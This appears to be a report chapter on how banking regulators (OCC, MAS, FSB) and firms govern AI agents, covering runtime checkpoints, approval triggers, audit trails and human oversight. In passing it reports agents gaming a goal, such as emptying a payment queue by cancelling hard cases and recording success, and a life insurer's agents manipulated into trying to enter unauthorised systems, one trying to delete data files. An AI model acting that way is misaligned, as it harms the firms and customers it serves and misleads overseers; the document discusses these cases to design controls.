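A credit-scoring model turns facts about an applicant into a single number, and a validator can run thousands of past applications through it and study the results. An agent handling the same application might request a credit report, obtain a payslip, check the employer's accounts or query the scoring model, in whatever order it chooses. With four tools and six steps, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences, before counting differences in what each tool returns. Validators can test only a small sample of these, and the agent may follow a different sequence the next time it handles the same case.

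Errors also accumulate over long sequences. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Testing single steps would greatly overstate the agent's reliability. Some mistakes will be harmless and the agent may correct others, so validators have to test whole tasks to find out how many matter.

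Outcomes analysis also needs a prediction to compare with events, so it can miss mistakes in an agent's actions. For example, an agent might correctly read that a borrower owes $1,200 and send an instruction to collect it. If the confirmation is slow to arrive, the agent might send the instruction again, and the bank would take $2,400 even though every figure the agent produced was accurate. Monitoring for an agent therefore has to count duplicate payments, reversals and attempts to exceed a limit, as well as wrong estimates.

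The vendor can also change the model after the validators have finished. The agencies recognise in their guidance that vendors may withhold code and data, but they still ask banks to monitor vendor models and analyse the results. This works tolerably well for a credit score that the vendor revises every few years, but hosted language models change so often that the bank must also reauthorise them after each change.

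Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that a change in an agent's authority or access can alter its risk. If a bank lets an agent that drafted payments start sending them, the agent's model and error rate may stay the same, but each error can now cost money.

Much of the older practice still applies to agents. A bank can list its agents, rank them and have independent experts challenge them. Under the guidance, a bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete can also limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Validation of an agent is never complete in the way it can be for a scoring model, so for agents these precautions have to become permanent.

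### Two readings of the exclusion

An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), accepts that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement just as banks needed a standard. Under the old approach, each model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and the new guidance doesn't make anyone responsible for the result. The article also warns that examiners will ask how a bank tests and challenges its agents whether or not a standard exists.

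The timing supports this reading. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a report from the same spring in which the OCC expected that banks might expand their use of agents "for material financial decisions". The OCC therefore foresaw that agents might do the kind of work that, under the guidance, requires the most rigour from other models.

The opposite reading is that any detailed standard written in April 2026 would soon have been wrong. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, and Orrick reports complaints that supervisors and banks had applied it more rigidly than its drafters intended. Tests designed for one generation of agents could likewise become a checklist that banks put their effort into passing. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that, a month before the 2026 guidance,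 bank associations asked the US standards institute for flexible, voluntary guidance that did not depend on any particular technology. The associations also have an interest in lighter rules.

The second reading is persuasive about test methods, which are changing quickly, but it is a much weaker reason to leave out the basics. A list of agents, a named owner for each and a tested way of stopping them would be useful whatever the next model can do. The agencies could have asked for these without prescribing any tests.

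### What the OCC added in November

The OCC came close to doing so on 4 November 2026, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI. The US government had begun to call AI "super intelligence" the month before. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance leaves out.

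In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests rating an agent's risk by the consequences of failure, the authority it is given and the degree of human oversight. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) describes the four illustrative tiers, which are shortened here.

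| Tier | Typical system | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts at least partly by itself, with serious effects that are hard to reverse | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions |
| 2, high | Acts while a person monitors it, or strongly influences a decision | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve, with reversible effects | Document summaries for credit memos |
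| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General questions from staff |

Reversibility and autonomy are useful additions to the older measure of materiality. Two agents that each pay out $10 million a month have the same exposure. If the bank can recall one agent's payments until the next morning but the other sends instant transfers, the second should have tighter limits.

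According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC also recognises that conventional validation may not suffice for systems whose outputs vary, that change often or that rely on another company's model. It encourages tests with hostile inputs and repeated similar prompts, along with rate limits, restricted permissions and ways to suspend an agent. Banks should also consider whether their contracts require vendors to give advance notice of material changes.

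Mayer Brown reports that a bank may define an agent's purpose in testable terms, and that examiners may treat activity outside that purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For example, if an agent authorised to pay domestic suppliers correctly pays a genuine foreign invoice, the bank loses nothing, but the payment shows that its controls did not keep the agent within its mandate.

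The framework still falls short of a standard. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. It is written for the OCC's examiners, so it does not bind the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. A risk committee can borrow its questions, but the framework does not set an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of tests.

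### The duties that still apply

A bank that uses an agent must still follow every law that governs the work. A lender must give refused applicants a notice of the reasons, and fair lending law applies whether a person or an agent refuses them. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's tiers depend partly on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for that notice. Consumer protection law covers what an agent tells customers about fees, and anti-money-laundering rules cover the alerts it closes.

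Banks also still have duties over their suppliers, although the wording may change. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agencies proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on managing outside companies, with comments due by 16 November. The proposal would let banks match their checks to the risk of each relationship and accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical.

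In the meantime, all three agencies want to know what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions and how banks can shut them down, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report of 13 October (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). But since 2 November, according to Crowell & Moring, OCC and FDIC examiners can issue a formal criticism, called a "matter requiring attention", only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. An agent missing from an inventory would probably not qualify by itself, so a committee that waits for examiners to object may not act until the weakness has become serious.

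### How FINRA and Canada differ

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, addressed agents as part of supervising brokers' conduct. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, it warned that agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their user intended and take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. It suggested that brokers monitor agents' access to systems, record their actions, decide where a person must be involved and restrict what agents can do. The report created no new requirements, but FINRA's existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a broker uses. Because those rules cover what happens in the business rather than how well a model predicts, they apply to a duplicate payment more naturally than model validation does.

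Canada kept AI inside model risk management. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods and is broad enough to cover the model behind an agent, though Singapore's guidelines go further by naming agents. A Canadian bank therefore has a clearer reason than an American one to put an agent's model in its inventory, rate its risk and review it throughout its use. Its validators will still have to work out how to test a system that chooses its own steps.

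## Singapore's guidelines and its framework for checking agents as they act

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The US agencies left agents out of their own guidance on AI risk.

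The guidelines set out principles for how an institution organises its use of AI, including who is accountable for it and how the institution rates its risks. They would not by themselves stop an agent from approving a bad loan. In July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published a design for preventing such actions, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), in which software checks an agent's actions before they take effect.

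### What MAS expects of the board

MAS published a draft of the guidelines in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* summarises the draft, and The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* describes the final version. Several differences between the two versions affect how a firm would govern an agent.

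| | Draft, November 2025 | Final version, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to comply | 12 months | 12 months for oversight, the inventory and risk ratings; 24 months for controls and staff capability |
| Oversight across departments | Dedicated oversight where AI risk is material | Existing committees may do it if they coordinate well enough |
| Where basic policies are enough | Institutions that have not built AI into their business | Uses where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm |
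| Agents | Covered | Covered, with a consultation on further guidance in 2027 |

The board and senior management must set the institution's risk appetite for AI and make clear who is accountable for which risks. They must also review AI policies regularly and set up internal incident reporting, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

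For an agent, both duties need precise wording. If a board decides that agents may commit no more than S$2 million a day in total, its managers can build and test that limit, whereas a declared "low appetite for AI risk" gives them nothing to measure. The board also has to define an incident. When a hard limit blocks an agent's attempt to exceed its authority, the institution loses nothing, but it should still report the attempt, because the agent may try again somewhere the limit does not apply.

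MAS says nobody needs to create an AI committee "solely to meet this expectation", provided the existing structure gives adequate oversight and coordination across departments. This will be a relief to smaller firms. For an agent that approves loans, the lending department sets its limits, the technology department issues its login, and compliance checks that it treats applicants fairly. A credit committee made up only of lenders might approve a sensible limit without learning that the agent's login allows ten times as much. Adding people from technology and compliance to that committee would probably do more good than creating an AI committee with no authority over lending.

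Institutions must have their oversight, inventory and risk ratings in place from 7 October 2027. Other requirements, including human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and duties over outside suppliers, can wait until 7 October 2028, according to *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao. A bank could therefore correctly rate an agent as high-risk a year before MAS expects it to have the matching controls.

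The later date gives institutions time to fix the many AI systems they already run, but it is a poor reason to give a new agent authority without controls. A committee can prevent this by making the controls a condition of the agent's mandate.

### How an institution would rate an agent

Under the final guidelines, the inventory records each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times. The draft's longer list included the system's dependencies, its validation status and its risk rating.

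The entry on approved uses is the most important one for an agent. "Credit assistant" could describe software that summarises applications or software that approves them. A reviewer can tell what to test from an entry that reads "approves unsecured business loans of up to S$50,000 per customer". Dependencies matter because one update to an outside company's model could change several agents on the same day.

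In the draft, MAS asked institutions to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. The Straits Times reports that the final version's criteria include the possible consequences of poor performance and the autonomy granted to the system, much like those in the OCC's framework.

The draft also distinguished inherent risk, the risk before any controls, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. For example, the lending agent might have a copy of a credit manager's login, which can approve loans of up to S$500,000. If the loan system itself rejects anything from the agent above S$50,000, the most the bank can lose on one mistaken approval falls to S$50,000. If that limit appears only in the agent's prompt, the possible loss is still S$500,000. A bank that treated the two limits as the same control would give the agent the same residual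 rating in both cases. The committee should ask what enforces each control before it accepts the lower rating.

An institution needs only basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, when poor performance by the AI is unlikely to do material harm. The Straits Times's examples are drafting emails, summarising internal meetings and designing marketing materials. Judging a use by its potential harm is better than the draft's test, which was whether the institution had integrated AI into its business, because a firm can use AI heavily for harmless work. But a use can become riskier after it has been rated. If an employee connects the meeting assistant to the email system so that it can send the agreed instructions to suppliers, a wrong summary might commit the firm to a purchase.

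Firms that responded to the draft had asked MAS how to handle embedded AI, which is AI built into other software. An accounting package might gain an agent through a routine update, and the finance team could switch it on without thinking of it as a new system. MAS would still hold the institution accountable, as it does for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide. Lianhe Zaobao reports that institutions should get enough assurance from a supplier, judge whether the product suits its intended use and add their own controls where the assurance falls short. If the risk still exceeds the institution's risk appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

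Those choices are practical only if the firm can make them quickly. For example, if an agent handles all of a firm's claims payments, the firm can suspend it only if someone else can pay claims the next day.

MAS has so far said little that applies only to agents. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong describes the approach as based on principles that institutions can apply proportionately as AI changes. Each firm therefore has to work out its own limits and approval triggers. The consultation planned for 2027 may help, but institutions will be setting up their inventories and ratings that same year.

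### How SAFR checks an action

SAFR applies when an agent is about to act. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as a framework that the industry developed under BuildFin.ai, an MAS initiative for using AI responsibly in finance. It is meant for agents that can act by themselves rather than only make recommendations. Fintech News Singapore lists starting payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications among the possible uses.

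SAFR addresses the problem that agents can act faster than people can practically intervene. According to Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026), it uses a set of governance checkpoints to keep an agent within mandates, policies and risk boundaries that the institution has set in advance. Baker McKenzie (2026) divides the framework into three parts: what the agent has authority to do, how the institution assesses a proposed action before carrying it out, and what records it keeps.

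A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes these runtime checks as a shift away from static oversight of models. Validators have to predict which steps an agent will choose, but a checkpoint examines only the action the agent has proposed, using the limits and account balances at that moment.

The checkpoint must be able to identify the agent making each request. Singapore's general framework for agents, which covers every industry, is useful here. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released it on 22 January 2026 (Haylock, 2026, *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*) and updated it in May. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage, and managing each agent's identity so that people can trace and control what it does.

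Many firms give several programs one shared login because it is easier to maintain. If three lending agents share a login, the loan system cannot apply a different limit to each one. No one can tell from its log which agent approved a bad loan, and the firm cannot cut off the faulty agent without cutting off all three. Giving each agent its own login solves these problems with little effort, and a firm can do it before it builds any checkpoint.

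### A loan application from request to outcome

A credit approval shows how the parts of SAFR would work together. The figures and the order of the steps are illustrative. A bank lets its agent approve unsecured loans to small businesses, up to S$50,000 per customer and S$2 million a day in total. A bakery applies for S$40,000.

1. The agent reads the application and the bakery's accounts and proposes a loan of S$40,000 over three years. At this stage the proposal commits the bank to nothing.
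2. The checkpoint identifies the agent and confirms that its mandate is in force and includes approving loans of this type. The amount is below S$50,000, so the agent appears to have the authority.
3. The checkpoint then looks up the bakery's existing debts in the bank's loan system. The bakery already owes S$25,000, so the new loan would bring the total to S$65,000, which is S$15,000 over the limit for one customer.
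4. The excess triggers human review. A credit officer sees the proposal, the existing debt and the limit, and may approve the loan, reduce it or refuse it. The officer offers S$25,000, which brings the bakery exactly to the limit.
5. The bank records the agent's proposal, the result of each check, and the officer's decision before it releases any money.
6. The loan system pays out S$25,000. It would reject an instruction for the original S$40,000, because the officer did not approve that amount.
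7. Four months later the bakery misses a payment, and a reviewer opens the record to find out whether the agent misread the accounts, the officer overlooked something or a reasonable loan simply went bad.

The third step works because the checkpoint gets the debt figure from the loan system. If it had relied on the agent's summary, an agent that missed the earlier loan would still have passed the check.

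Fintech News Singapore reports that under SAFR an institution records decisions in the fifth step, before it executes the actions in the sixth. A log of completed loans would show only an ordinary loan of S$25,000, but the earlier record also shows that the agent proposed S$40,000 to a customer who could borrow only S$25,000 more. If the agent makes such proposals every day, it is probably failing to look up existing debts, and the bank can correct that before a checkpoint misses an excessive proposal.

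However, if the recording system fails, a bank that records first must either hold every loan or let loans through without evidence. The bank should hold a business loan, because an hour's delay does little harm. For an agent that hedges a trading position, the same delay could do more harm than the missing record, so the bank might instead hand the trades to a person until the system recovers. The bank has to make that choice in advance and write it into the agent's mandate.

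Human review takes up much more time if the bank sets its limits badly. Suppose the agent handles 60 applications a day and an officer needs 20 minutes to review one properly. If a tenth of the applications go to review, the work takes two hours a day. If the bank lowers the limit so that half go to review, it takes ten hours, more than one officer can manage. The officer will then either fall behind or start approving applications without reading them. A committee should therefore see a forecast of the number of referrals whenever it changes a limit, and the actual number afterwards.

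A checkpoint can enforce only the rules the bank has given it, using only the facts it has. If the baker owns a second company and applies again in its name, the limit for one customer will not stop the loan unless the bank's records link the two companies. An application backed by forged accounts would also pass if the loan was within every limit, so a bank still has to test the agent's judgement before granting the mandate and sample its approvals afterwards.

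### Who wrote SAFR and how far to trust it

MAS wrote SAFR together with large financial institutions and financial technology companies. These firms know how payment and loan systems behave and where a check could fit, which gives the design a practical basis. They also want to use or sell agents, and a framework that shows how agents can act safely makes that easier. Their interest is a reason to seek evidence from someone with less at stake, though not to reject the design.

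Baker McKenzie emphasises that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what MAS may require later. Banks can therefore ignore SAFR without breaking any rule, and adopting it does not automatically satisfy the October guidelines. Still, SAFR would help with several of the controls due in 2028, especially human oversight and monitoring.

SAFR is a proposal, and MAS's involvement does not show that the framework's checkpoints work. To judge that, a risk committee would need to know how many improper actions they stop, how many proper ones they delay and how often an agent gets around them. Submitting an oversized request is enough to test a fixed limit, but the approval step is harder to judge. SAGE-Fin, the similar research design that issues a receipt for each trade, had passed only tests that its own developers wrote.

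A bank can collect some of this evidence at low risk by running the checkpoints in shadow mode, where the agent makes proposals and the checkpoints test them, but employees still decide every loan. After 2,000 applications, the bank can review the loans that the checkpoints would have allowed but its officers refused. Some of these refusals will be officers' mistakes. The others show which rules the checkpoints are missing.

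### What the MindForge toolkit offers

The guidelines set out what an institution should have in place, and the MindForge toolkit helps institutions build it. MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) announced the toolkit on 20 March. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners developed it, and it covers agents as well as older kinds of AI.

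The law firm Linklaters describes three handbooks designed to be used together. One gives executives the main considerations, another explains how to carry out each practice, and the third contains case studies of individual institutions. Yeo (2026), in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*, names the Singaporean bank DBS among the institutions that contributed case studies.

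Case studies that institutions write about themselves are better evidence of what can be done than of what works. A bank will usually choose an example that went well, and a control that suits DBS may need more engineers than a small insurer employs. A committee can still use these case studies to question its own managers. If another bank keeps an up-to-date inventory of its agents, managers who say this is impossible should explain what is different about their bank.

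The toolkit also appeared more than six months before the final guidelines, while MAS was still considering comments on the draft. An institution that followed the toolkit early should check its arrangements against the final text, particularly if it was planning a new committee or expected all controls to be due at the same time.

### What a small institution could adopt

A small insurer or payment company is unlikely to build SAFR's checkpoints, but it can get much of the benefit by giving its agents less authority. Suppose a firm with 50 employees has an agent that prepares 200 supplier payments a month. If an employee needs two minutes to check and send each one, letting the agent send them would save less than seven hours a month. That is a small benefit for the work of building and staffing a checkpoint system and a log of every action. If the agent only drafts the payments, the firm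 still keeps most of the time saved on reading invoices and entering details.

When a small firm wants an agent to act alone, it may be able to use checks that other companies already run. Many business bank accounts let the customer set a daily limit and require a second person to approve larger payments. The bank enforces the daily limit outside the agent and applies it to the day's total, provided that the agent cannot change the account's settings. A firm could open a separate account for the agent, transfer S$5,000 to it each Monday and allow no overdraft, so that the agent cannot spend more than the balance. The bank statement also records the payments, though not the reasons for them, and the agent cannot edit it.

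The firm's existing management committee can oversee all this, and a spreadsheet is enough to inventory five or ten systems. Under the draft, a branch or subsidiary of a foreign group could also use its parent's framework. That would save work, but the local board should set its own limits because the parent's may be far too large. A cap of S$1 million a day might be cautious for an international bank but exceed the entire capital of its smallest subsidiary.

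## The Financial Stability Board's advice on when an agent must ask for approval

Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, also leads the AI group at the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB (2026) took comments on draft advice about AI until 22 July 2026 and published the final report on 15 October, eight days after MAS issued its own guidelines. Singapore's SAFR framework concentrates on software that checks an agent's actions, while the FSB gives more attention to the people who approve those actions.

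The FSB published its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 10 June 2026. Four of its 12 practices concern the whole firm: direction from the board, accountability, risk management and keeping up with the technology. The other eight concern particular uses of AI, including assessing risks, choosing, testing and securing systems, and managing outside suppliers. Practice 10 covers human oversight.

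The FSB calls the list a "menu" and does not intend it as an international standard. It expects more from a large bank that uses AI in critical work than from a small firm that uses it for minor tasks. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless expects the practices to influence supervisors. A bank that ignores one of them may therefore have to explain why.

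### Six forms of human oversight

In the draft, the FSB considers oversight effective only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An employee who understands the payments still lacks the incentive if they earn a bonus for clearing the queue, and lacks the authority if they can comment on a payment but not stop it. The FSB also wants different staff to design a system and to monitor it in use. It describes six common forms of oversight.

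| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | An employee approves each health insurance claim |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors the work | A payments officer investigates a reported rise in duplicate payments |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot answers routine questions and passes frustrated customers to staff |
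| Human in command | Decide how much the AI may do and set its boundaries | A risk committee lets an agent trade only in approved funds |
| Kill switch | Halt the AI or restrict what it can do | A trading desk disables a faulty algorithm |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's output | A customer challenges the refusal of a loan |

The duplicate payments and the approved funds are illustrations, and the other examples are the FSB's. A firm can combine several forms, which act at different times. Approval comes before the money moves, and a kill switch limits the damage once someone has noticed a problem. Contestability depends on the affected person complaining, so it is more likely to catch a wrongly refused loan than an overpayment to a fraudster.

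The FSB favours keeping a human in command of agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that people cannot review every decision once a firm has many agents. A single agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The FSB therefore expects that firms will sometimes need a second AI system to monitor those steps. That may be unavoidable, but Anthropic's shop showed that a supervising agent can share the blind spots of the agent it supervises.

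Human command can include human approval of particular steps. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to settle a week's invoices, of which 12 send money and the rest read documents or compare figures. The people in command can require approval for some or all of the 12 and leave the other steps to monitoring software. Their most important decision is which steps need approval, and they record it in the mandate as approval triggers.

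### Controls on agents that execute transactions

The June draft suggests controls for agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money:

- A person approves transactions above a certain value, or two people authorise them.
- The agent has no direct access to payment systems, so a person has to execute each payment.
- The firm keeps an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

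If a firm adopts the second control in full, a person executes every payment, and the value threshold only determines which payments need a second person's approval. If the firm wants the agent to send small payments alone, it must give the agent some access to the payment system, and the threshold becomes the amount at which a person first sees a payment. The FSB does not choose between these arrangements or suggest a threshold amount.

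A middle option is to give the agent credentials that work only for payments below the threshold. Larger payments would go into a queue, and only an employee's login could release them. A mistake in the agent's reasoning could then cause a small wrong payment but not a large one. The firm would still need to cap the agent's total payments.

The FSB wants firms to record agents' decisions as well as their transactions. For each decision an agent makes by itself, the record may include the agent's reasoning, the data and tools it used, the outcome and how the agent interpreted success. This interpretation can expose a badly chosen goal. For example, an agent told to clear a queue of failed payments might record success because the queue is empty, even though it emptied the queue by cancelling every difficult case.

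The reasoning in such a record is weak evidence, as the experiments with trading agents showed. A list of the tools and data an agent used is stronger evidence, provided that other systems create it. The FSB suggests looking for agents that query more databases or open customer records more widely than their task requires. If an invoice agent starts reading payroll files, the firm can investigate before any money has moved and without asking the agent for an explanation.

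### Finding reviewers who approve everything

The FSB tells firms to analyse patterns of human oversight and investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, which it calls rubber-stamping. It also suggests rewarding the quality of reviewers' decisions, partly to counter automation bias, which may have contributed to Citigroup's failed trade.

A perfect approval record can mean two quite different things. Take a reviewer who has approved 400 payments out of 400. If one payment in 100 is bad, the chance of meeting none in 400 is

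0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

so the reviewer has almost certainly approved at least one bad payment. If only one in 1,000 is bad, the chance is about 67%, and the record is what a careful reviewer would usually produce. The firm cannot tell which case it is in from the approval rate alone.

Assigning payments to reviewers at random makes the pattern easier to interpret. If two people each review 400 payments from the same queue, and one refuses 12 while the other refuses none, they are probably applying different standards. If they applied the same standards, the chance that one person would make all 12 refusals would be about 1 in 2,000. The stricter reviewer could still be wrong, so a third person should examine the 12 refusals and a sample of the approvals. Planting incorrect requests, as Hsu and colleagues propose, would be a more direct test.

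Firms should be careful about turning the approval rate into a target. A reviewer who knows that a 100% rate looks suspicious can refuse a few harmless payments each week without reading any more closely. How often a reviewer opens the invoice is harder to fake, though not impossible.

The FSB also asks firms to investigate the opposite pattern, in which reviewers keep overriding an agent in ways that suggest it is pursuing the wrong objective. If credit officers reduce most of the loans an agent proposes, the agent may be using the wrong limit or aiming for a volume target. The firm should correct that, rather than retrain the officers, before it considers letting the agent decide more cases alone.

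### What the final report changed

The final report still contains 12 voluntary practices, but the FSB strengthened its advice on agents. CNA reports that the FSB did this because of comments on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Interest was already considerable in June. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported actively using agents, though more than half of those users were still running pilots.

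Two of the changes concern approval. The FSB now says that more intensive human oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. In the draft, it had already suggested approval for high-risk actions, steps outside an agent's original scope and transactions above a certain value. It now asks firms to set the conditions in advance, which makes it harder to leave the decision to whoever is on duty or to the agent.

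A trigger is clear if software can test it against the firm's own records before the action. For example, a firm could use "payment to an account that someone added or changed in the last 30 days" instead of "unusual payment", which is too vague to test. An agent's confidence in its own answer is a poor trigger on its own, because an agent may be very confident about a forged invoice it has accepted. The FSB does, however, mention low confidence scores as one reason for a person to intervene.

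InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final version links the intensity of oversight to a use's materiality and risk and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. An insurer could turn each of these into a trigger for an agent that pays claims. The agent would have to wait for approval if:

- the payout is above £5,000 (materiality);
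- the claimant's bank details changed in the last 30 days (risk);
- the agent proposes a step outside its usual work, such as admitting liability in a disputed accident (autonomy);
- more than one policy covers the loss (complexity);
- the software cannot link the payout to a clause in the policy and a document in the file (explainability).

Only the first of these depends on an amount. Some dangerous actions involve no amount, as in a life insurer's case that the FSB describes. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that testers could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files. A rule about payments above £5,000 would not have covered the attempted deletion. The insurer would do better to remove the agent's permission to delete files than to ask someone to approve each attempt.

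Using several triggers also increases the number of claims to review. If each of the five independently applies to 5% of claims, about 23% of claims will meet at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). An insurer that staffed for one trigger would have more than four times as many claims to review as it expected.

The draft also suggests triggers for changing the form of oversight, based on performance measures or users' requests. For instance, an insurer could let its agent pay small claims without approval but require approval for every claim if errors exceed 1% in any week. The FSB generally prefers firms to set such thresholds before they see the results. Otherwise, a manager who depends on the agent can find a reason to accept an error rate of 1.4%.

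### Whether to treat an agent as an employee

In its June draft, the FSB suggested that firms with growing numbers of agents could adapt their human resources controls and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". The final report replaced this advice with a warning that agents do not reason like humans. Lawyers at the American firm Debevoise & Plimpton defend employee-style controls.

Such controls make practical sense. A bank already has procedures for giving a new employee a role, a manager, a login and a signing limit, and for withdrawing them when the employee leaves, and its auditors know how to test those procedures. If the bank treats an agent as ordinary software, it may install it without deciding what its job is or who answers for it.

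Employees rely on a lot of knowledge that isn't written in the procedures. An accounts clerk told to reduce the number of overdue invoices will know not to pay the ones the firm is disputing or change their due dates, so a manager would never think to forbid either action. An agent with the same goal might do either, since both reduce the number.

Comparing an agent to a human officer is most likely to mislead a risk committee when it is deciding on a promotion. An officer who has handled small loans well for a year has usually shown some judgement that will carry over to larger ones. An agent's good record is evidence about a much narrower range of conditions. For example, the models in Ling and colleagues' portfolio experiment had a good record until the return target became unattainable.

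The FSB's draft advice on cybersecurity already recommends "dynamic" access management for agents, because the usual methods for human users have limitations. An employee's login typically keeps the same permissions for months. Under dynamic management, software can grant, change or remove permissions in real time. For example, an agent could have access to one supplier's records only while it checks that supplier's invoice.

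Most of the useful controls do not depend on who is right about the analogy.

| Control for an employee | What a firm can keep for an agent | What it has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal login | A separate identity for each agent | Permissions last only as long as the task needs them |
| Signing limit | A maximum amount | The payment system enforces it |
| Probation | More authority after good results | Testing starts again after a change to the model, tools or prompt |
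| Line manager | A named person who is accountable | Software monitors the steps that a manager has no time to read |
| Code of conduct | A list of prohibited actions | Technical blocks replace a signed promise |
| Leaving procedure | The firm withdraws all access | The procedure also covers copies and any agents that the agent created |

The draft's transaction controls also make sense without the analogy between agents and employees. Approval above a set value, restricted access to payment systems and an audit trail are sensible for a clerk, and at least as sensible for a system that may misread its goal. By dropping the analogy, the firm mainly loses comforting assumptions, such as the belief that an agent understands the policy because it has completed its training module.

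### Industry's objection to prescriptive rules

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, broadly supported the draft. GFMA's *Global Correspondence* says the association particularly welcomed the FSB's recognition that firms can adapt their existing processes. But in its July 2026 letter, GFMA (2026) asked for a principles-based approach and objected to the practices and case studies becoming prescriptive.

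The worry is reasonable even though the practices aren't binding, because an examiner who has read about one insurer's approval process may start asking every insurer why it doesn't do the same. A fixed amount would be worse. Requiring approval for every payment above $10,000 might suit a small broker, but it would overwhelm the staff of a bank that routinely pays suppliers ten times as much. But GFMA's members have an interest in keeping their freedom, and "principles" can be so general that no one can tell whether a firm has followed them.

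In its final wording on triggers, the FSB avoids much of the problem by asking for clear conditions and letting each firm choose them. An outsider can then check whether the agent stopped when the firm's own rule required it to, without deciding whether £5,000 or £8,000 was the right threshold.

### The cost of human review

Cost is the harder objection to answer. The consultancy McKinsey has put human oversight at 70% to 75% of one agent's variable running costs, those that rise with its workload. The figure covers a single agent, so it is no guide to what another firm would pay, but it suggests that a manager seeking savings would look at oversight first. If that agent's variable costs were £100,000 a year, halving the oversight would save at least £35,000, while halving the cost of everything else would save at most £15,000.

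Reviewing only the riskier actions reduces the bill without abandoning approval. At five minutes each, 1,000 payments would take about 83 hours of work a day. If 30 of them meet a trigger, the reviews take two and a half hours. Whether those are the right 30 depends on how likely each payment is to be wrong and how much the firm would lose. Ignoring the cost of wrongly refused payments, a review is worth its cost when

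p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the payment is bad, d the chance that the reviewer catches a bad one, L the loss if nobody does and c the cost of the review. Five minutes of an employee's time at £36 an hour costs £3. If one payment in 1,000 is bad and reviewers catch half of the bad ones, review is worthwhile for losses above £6,000. For payments to new suppliers, where perhaps one in 100 is bad, the figure falls to £600. A single threshold of £6,000 would therefore leave many risky payments to new suppliers without a review that would have paid for itself.

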